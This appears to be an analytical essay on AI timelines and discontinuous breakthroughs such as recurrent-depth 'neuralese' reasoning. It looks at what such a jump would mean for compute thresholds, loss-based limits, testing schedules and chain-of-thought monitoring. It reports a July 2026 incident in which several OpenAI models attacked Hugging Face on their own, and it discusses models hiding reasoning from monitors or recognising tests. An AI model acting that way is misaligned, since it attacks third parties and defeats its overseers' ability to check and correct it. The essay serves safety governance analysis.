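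Alexander thinks the real wait will probably be shorter. The easiest discoveries may be gone, but the number of researchers has grown very quickly, and AI will increasingly help them. The larger weakness is the choice of starting date. His list of landmark discoveries includes reasoning models in 2024. For another advance of that size, the same rule gives a median wait of two years and a 25% chance within eight months. The estimate depends on how big an advance must be to count, and the rule provides no way to decide that. It also doesn't predict whether the next paradigm would cause a jump.

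### An architectural change with a date

*AI 2027* describes a specific breakthrough and dates it to March 2027. In the scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain, with the help of thousands of AI researchers, gives its model "neuralese recurrence and memory". The new model can still write out its reasoning, but it can also feed its internal representations back into its early layers, so it can carry much more information and reason for longer without words. Together with a better training method, this leads to a superhuman coder.

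In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues presented this as one possible future. According to a later note, 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, and their median dates were somewhat later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says they wanted the story to be as plausible as its detail allowed, because specific claims are useful even when each is unlikely. If breakthroughs came at random about once every eight years, the chance of one in any given month would be about 1%.

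Something similar happened about six months earlier than forecast. On 3 September 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) described reports that OpenAI's Astra used recurrent depth, which could make its reasoning harder to monitor.

But the match is only partial. The scenario's model carries its hidden reasoning from one token to the next, so it can reason for a long time without writing anything down. According to OpenAI, Astra at most doubles GPT-4's depth. The idea also came from human researchers rather than an automated workforce, and Astra's overall lead was small.

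Other developments have been slower than in the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. The August update gave a range of 70% to 90%. At 75%, the events the scenario places in March 2027 would happen around the end of October 2027, so recurrence came more than a year ahead of the adjusted schedule.

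Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much larger gap in the length of research tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability. Naam puts the scenario's task lengths at 111 times those seen inside OpenAI and 114 times those inside Google. Real work is messier than benchmark tasks, so part of the gap comes from differences in what each measure covers. Still, the scenario predicted the date of an architectural change more accurately than what the change would accomplish.

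### Surveys and recent forecasts

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 AI researchers. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI.

This shows that most of those researchers expected AGI to need something new, but not that they expected a jump. The new element could arrive gradually, or it could be a training method rather than an architecture. "Current approaches" also means something different now. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model only six months before the survey appeared, and developers have since greatly expanded their use of reinforcement learning.

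Answers about dates are even less stable. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics that gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for full automation of all occupations. The two milestones are so similar that much of the gap probably comes from the wording.

Individual forecasts have since moved back and forth. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes short timelines after the first reasoning models, scepticism during 2025, and a sudden return in early 2026 to predictions that an intelligence explosion was imminent. During the sceptical period, Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress that year had been somewhat faster than before, but without any very large jumps. Greenblatt concluded that if AI research became fully automated before 2028, the most likely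 cause would be a fairly large breakthrough that broke the trend.

By November 2026, several forecasters expected something close to that without naming such a breakthrough. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano thought AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. Christiano has long argued for continuous progress, so a very short timeline doesn't require a belief in jumps. These are the views of a few people who follow one another's work, and Mowshowitz also lists many sceptics. The views are more recent than the AAAI survey but much less representative.

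### Breakthroughs that arrive at random

A simple model can show what an explicit breakthrough would do to a forecast. Suppose breakthroughs arrive independently at an average rate of $\lambda$ per year. The chance of at least one in $t$ years is

$$P = 1-e^{-\lambda t}$$

If deep learning in 2010 and the transformer in 2017 count as breakthroughs, there have been two in about 16 years, or one every eight years. At that rate, the chance of at least one more in the next five years is 46%, which includes a 33% chance of exactly one and a 13% chance of two or more.

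Suppose 70% of breakthroughs deliver one extra year of progress, 25% deliver three years and 5% deliver ten. The average breakthrough then adds almost two years. These sizes are guesses, loosely based on the transformer, AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. AI Impacts considers steps of more than ten years rare in technology generally, and in this model a ten-year step comes only once every 160 years.

Without breakthroughs, the next five years would bring five years of progress at the usual rate. When the forecast allows for breakthroughs, the median is still five years, because the chance of one is below 50%, but the average rises to 6.2. There is an 18% chance of at least eight years of progress and a 3% chance of at least 15.

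This effect holds only over short periods. Beyond about five and a half years, at least one breakthrough becomes more likely than not, and the median starts to move too. The effect also depends on a breakthrough's size in years staying fixed, which it wouldn't if ordinary progress sped up.

### Counting a breakthrough twice

The calculation above has a serious flaw if the usual rate comes from historical data. A trend fitted to the years since 2010 already includes the effects of deep learning and the transformer. Its slope averages years with and without breakthroughs, so adding breakthroughs at the historical rate counts their contribution twice.

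Correcting this requires removing the old breakthroughs before adding random new ones. In the example, breakthroughs contribute an average of 0.24 years of progress per year (1.95 divided by 8). If the fitted trend advances one year of progress per year, ordinary improvements must account for the other 0.76. The table gives the chance of reaching a milestone that is five years away on the fitted trend.

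| Years from now | Fitted trend alone | Breakthroughs added to the fitted trend | Past breakthroughs removed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 7% | 2% |
| 3 | 0% | 13% | 11% |
| 4 | 0% | 39% | 18% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Adding breakthroughs without the correction can only make the milestone come sooner. With the correction, it may also come later, because progress in a period without breakthroughs is slower than average. The median moves from 5 years to 5.5, while the range widens much more. There is a 10% chance of reaching the milestone within 2.8 years and a 44% chance that no breakthrough arrives and the milestone takes 6.6 years. A real forecast would also include uncertainty about ordinary progress, which would smooth out these numbers.

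Recent trends make it harder to tell what the slope already includes. Greenblatt found that METR's time horizon had doubled about every 210 days historically, but about every 135 days in 2025. In Kokotajlo's calculations for the AI Futures Project, the Automated Coder arrived in 2034 with simple exponential growth and the long-run doubling time. Using a recent doubling time of about four months moved its arrival to 2030.

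Kokotajlo suspected that the faster growth came mostly from expanding reinforcement learning, which companies couldn't keep expanding at the same pace once it used most of their training compute. A forecaster who extends the faster trend therefore already assumes that something will replace those gains when they run out. If the replacement is a new architecture, adding it to the forecast as a separate event would count it twice.

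Ordinary noise can also look like a breakthrough. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a January prediction that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at the time, at about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. At the historical rate this was almost nine months of progress, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 hours, which would mean almost no progress, to 66 hours, which would mean more than two years of it.

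Adding a breakthrough to a forecast makes sense when the period used to fit the model contained none, or when there is a specific reason, such as automated research, to expect larger or more frequent breakthroughs than in the past. But some models, such as the AI Futures Project's, already make research speed up as AI improves. A forecaster using one of these should add only the breakthroughs that this acceleration doesn't include.

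## What a jump would mean for safety preparation

A forecaster can allow for a breakthrough by widening a range of dates, but a safety rule has to specify when a developer must test a model, notify a regulator or stop. Many rules define that point by training compute, elapsed time or a test score, and they work best if capability changes little between checks.

### Compute thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

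If a new architecture had a compute-equivalent gain of 10×, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations would have a loss of 2.23 instead of 2.31, based on an extrapolation of the fitted curve for modern transformers.

The more serious effect is that a developer could reach the same ability below the threshold, without any of the extra duties, because it now takes 10²⁴ operations instead of 10²⁵. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need only 29 days for 10²⁴ operations, compared with more than nine months for 10²⁵, so many more organisations could train such a model.

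Ordinary progress also makes the threshold outdated, but regulators can plan for it. If efficiency improves tenfold a year and a regulator lowers the threshold tenfold at each yearly review, the threshold is never more than 10× out of date. A tenfold breakthrough between two reviews would leave it up to 100× out of date. The Act lets the Commission change the threshold as algorithms improve, or designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk based on other evidence. Both take time, and the second works only if somebody notices the model.

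Compute thresholds already miss capable models, even without an obvious jump in capability. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports his view that many recent gains came from better algorithms and that using only a 10²⁶ threshold, the level in California's SB 53, would miss some capable models. He added that relying on this threshold had left an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face outside the rules.

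Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. But another tenfold gain in efficiency would cancel the change.

International agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters have the same weakness. Plan A, one proposed agreement, would let researchers publish better algorithms, assuming that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to make dangerous use of them. If frontier models need less compute than outsiders thought, inspectors would have to watch many more clusters, and a sudden efficiency gain would immediately add more. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's figure includes post-training. A reply to the post notes that McCandlish said "most" models, so the largest, such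 as Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

Almost two years earlier, Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had objected more broadly that governments were writing laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs would produce the most capable models, just as companies were turning to reasoning models. The first reasoning models added very little to total training compute, so regulators relying on a compute threshold would hardly have noticed the change.

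Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would instead limit all the compute that a company uses to improve capabilities. This would slow down the large runs needed to exploit a new architecture, although after a tenfold gain in efficiency, the permitted compute would achieve what previously took ten times as much. Their definition also treats activities that need little compute as negligible. That is reasonable for most development work, but it wouldn't prevent the discovery of a new design, since inventing the transformer took very little compute by current standards.

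### Deciding when to test

AI companies have their own rules for when to test models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for tests after a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. The companies have since revised these documents, but the early rules show how a testing schedule depends on the speed of progress.

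If effective compute grows 50× a year, it doubles about every two months, quadruples in just over four and grows sixfold in five and a half. These intervals would have been reasonable for smooth progress. A jump would also set off the triggers at 2×, 4× and 6×, because effective compute includes efficiency, and a tenfold gain exceeds all three.

But the developer has to know how large the gain is. Suppose small experiments show a 3× gain at a scale where the old design needs 10²¹ operations. That gain is too small to meet a fourfold trigger. If it grows with compute as quickly as the transformer's gain over the LSTM did, it will be about 75× at a scale where the old design needs 10²⁶ operations.

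A test also has to give enough warning. Suppose a company adds protections when a model comes within five ECI points of a level it considers dangerous. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, the company would have about four months before models reached that level. But a tenfold gain is worth roughly eight points, so one model could score just too low to trigger the protections and the next could score above the dangerous level.

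Scores can show a gain from any source, including a new architecture. According to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic began tracking a score of this kind in its framework evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. But a developer can measure the score only once it has a model to test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also find, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that tests of the abilities that matter in AI research are falling behind the models. If the previous model was already close to the maximum score, a test would show that the next one was better but not by how much.

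### Limits based on loss

When Pachocki published OpenAI's losses, he also proposed a different kind of rule. Developers would agree on "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as developing a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning. They would then set the next limit.

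AI companies had already promised under a White House accord on superintelligence to develop shared standards, and Sam Altman thinks a discussion of loss could help. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that several people at OpenAI quickly stressed that this wasn't yet a specific proposal.

A loss limit could catch an architectural jump that a compute threshold would miss. Suppose developers agree not to go below a loss of 2.23. The old design reaches that loss at about 10²⁶ operations, and the tenfold more efficient design reaches it at 10²⁵. The limit applies to both designs at the same quality of prediction. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, prefers limits on loss to limits on compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

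Loss also has an advantage over benchmark scores because developers measure it throughout pretraining. If a new design improves faster than expected, they can stop training before it crosses the limit.

Kaplan replied on 4 December that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) sets them out:

1. Loss doesn't register gains from reinforcement learning. A limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.
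2. Developers could easily get round the limit. They could change the training method so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as capable, at almost no cost.
3. Developers would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of producing AI that acts against human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

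The second drawback depends on who chooses the test text. A company that measures loss on its own code could leave similar code out of pretraining and add it later. This would be harder if an outside evaluator tested the model on secret, varied text. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures, but agrees that a company could easily sabotage its result on a known dataset.

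Different tokenizers would also make a common limit unfair. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, so their loss per token is lower and they would seem closer to the limit. Measuring loss per character on the same text would largely solve this.

A more basic problem is that a limit could itself create a jump. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that algorithmic progress would keep accumulating while developers waited. Lorica reports that Anthropic also expects companies to use the time to find better ways to train. If developers waited at a limit for a year while efficiency improved tenfold and available compute grew fivefold, the next model could have 50 times the effective compute of the last one. An ordinary year of progress would then arrive in one step, with no models in between to study.

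Setting the next limit only slightly beyond the first would reduce this risk. Stein-Perlman would rather cap total compute or require a delay before companies use new models. He also doubts that anyone will soon find a way to get strong evidence that continuing is safe.

The table shows whether three kinds of measurement would reveal different advances.

| Advance | Training compute | Pretraining loss | Ability tests after training |
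|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining becomes ten times as efficient | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning improves | Only if it uses much more compute | No | Yes |
| A new design greatly improves one narrow skill | No | Barely | Only if a test covers the skill |
| A new learning algorithm doesn't predict text | Only if it needs a lot of compute | No comparable figure | Yes, if somebody tests it |
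| A model reasons less visibly, with no gain in ability | No | No | No |

Kaplan would therefore track three measures in addition to loss: the model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal reports that Kaplan also wants companies to let in outside auditors to check the figures, including those for models that outsiders can't use. Of these measures, only the test of evading monitoring directly addresses the last row of the table.

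### Weaker oversight without a jump

A new architecture can make a model harder to supervise even if the model is no more capable. Developers use other AI systems to check the written working of reasoning models for signs of unauthorised plans. This works partly because a transformer can do only a limited amount of sequential computation before it has to write something down.

As a simplified example, suppose a problem takes 1,000 steps in a fixed order and a network can do 100 of them for each token it writes. The network has to spread the work over at least ten tokens, so it has to write down some intermediate results. A second network that can do 1,000 steps per token, thanks to recurrent depth, can solve the problem without writing any. Both networks would get the same score on a test of such problems, but a monitor would have much less to read from the second.

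Other kinds of oversight may also depend on the model's design. A tool trained to recognise deception from one layer's activity has to be adapted, or at least retested, when that layer runs several times for each token. But limits on which files and networks a model can reach don't depend on its internal design.

This became a public dispute when OpenAI used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra. Kahn describes the technique as a way to process each prompt with less computing power, at a time when many businesses were complaining about the cost of frontier models. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to use it even if it doesn't make models more capable.

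Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote that if the reports were true, the company had apparently crossed one of the few lines the industry otherwise respects. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the decision potentially reckless. He pointed to a July 2026 incident in which several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face on their own. Reading the models' written reasoning was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what had happened.

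Several other researchers were less worried about Astra itself. They feared that it would normalize the technique, and that competitors would extend it until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning.

Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers answered that the company had limited its use of recurrent depth so that Astra's reasoning stayed readable. Pachocki also expected monitoring to become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", and said that strengthening it was a central aim of OpenAI's research. In his later proposal for common limits, he expects that as loss falls further, current methods of checking a model's behaviour will work less well and models will recognise more often that they are being tested.

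Raschka questions, with good reason, whether looping has anything to do with the rumours that Astra hides its reasoning. A looped transformer can still write a full chain of reasoning, and a company can hide that text from customers whatever architecture it uses. A model without looping can also leave important considerations out of what it writes.

OpenAI says Astra at most doubles GPT-4's depth, which in the example above would reduce the minimum only from ten tokens to five. This makes OpenAI's defence of Astra plausible, but it doesn't resolve the worry about precedent, because the technique doesn't limit later models to a doubling.

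To test how much the design matters, OpenAI could train one model with recurrent depth and one without it to the same ability. It could then give both models tasks that are easier to complete by breaking a rule, and count how often a monitor detects violations from the written reasoning alone. If the monitor did equally well with both models, the architecture would be a minor concern at that depth.

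### Learning from weaker systems

Gradual progress has an important safety advantage because people can find problems in weaker models before stronger models make those problems dangerous. In the Hugging Face incident, investigators saw how models could behave when attacking a real company, and could still read the models' reasoning. With its evidence about flawed training environments, Anthropic can fix a specific problem before it trains a more capable model.

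The time developers have to find a solution depends on the capability gap between the harmless version of a problem and the dangerous one. If the gap is ten ECI points and capability rises 14 points a year, they have about eight and a half months. A tenfold efficiency gain in that period would leave them about six weeks. A jump worth 27 months of progress, like the one extrapolated earlier for a design that scaled as well as the transformer, could skip the harmless version.

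Smooth progress can also be too fast. If the yearly rate doubled, the same ten points would take just over four months. Developers would get some warning from a break in the trend, but they would have less time to learn from the mistakes of each later generation of models.

The opposing view is that experience with old models may not apply to new ones. How serious this is depends on what each safety method relies on. Better training environments should remain useful after a change of architecture if developers still use reinforcement learning. Monitoring written reasoning stops working if the new model no longer needs to write out its reasoning. Developers can run behavioural tests on any model, but the results may mean little if the model recognises that it is being tested.

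Much of what developers have learned would probably still apply to a modified transformer, even if it caused a jump. Very little might apply to Byrnes's brain-like algorithm. It would learn continually, so the results of a test before release wouldn't hold for the system a month later, and it might not produce written reasoning at all. Developers could face this problem even if the new algorithm improved gradually.

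### Preparing under uncertainty

Several precautions are useful whether or not a jump is likely:

- Companies can give outside evaluators access before release. In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company says it plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They could learn of a new architecture months before the public saw its effects.
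- Companies can report how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic has published a first set of these figures. Changes in them could give warning of faster progress from any cause.
- Developers can wait before using a new model for AI research. Dario Amodei has proposed a fixed number of days after training for models that advance the frontier. The delay applies even if nobody has recognised how capable the model is, though a much better model might need a longer one.
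- Regulators can combine triggers, so that a model needs closer examination if it exceeds a compute threshold, a loss limit or an ability score. A breakthrough is less likely to escape all of them.
- Developers can strengthen security and restrict what models can reach. These protections work for any architecture, although a more capable model may be better at finding ways round them.

Other precautions are harder to justify without a substantial chance of a jump. A company could protect every model as if it were three years more advanced than its tests suggest, but this would be expensive and would make most models less useful. In the illustrative forecast with one breakthrough every eight years, steps of three years or more arrive about once every 27 years, which is a chance of just under 4% in any given year. That could still justify such protection if the possible harm were catastrophic,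 but the decision would depend heavily on guesses about how large breakthroughs are and how often they happen.

Developing oversight tools for architectures that nobody uses yet is a similar gamble. Tools for looped transformers are already worth having, but developing them for a brain-like algorithm is much riskier because researchers don't know what they would be monitoring.

A less demanding option is for a company to take extra precautions only when it adopts a new design. It could train versions with 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the planned compute, give each one full post-training, and test them for dangerous abilities before starting the final run. Together, the three runs would use about 11% as much compute as the final one. If the final run takes four months, the same cluster could finish them in about two weeks, though post-training and testing would add more time.

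Each step would then involve a tenfold increase in compute, equal to about seven months of ordinary progress, instead of the full gain at once. Developers already train small versions to fit scaling curves, so they would mainly need to add post-training and safety tests. If a design's important abilities appear only near full scale, this approach would work poorly, and the company would also need to pause the final run at set points to test the unfinished model.
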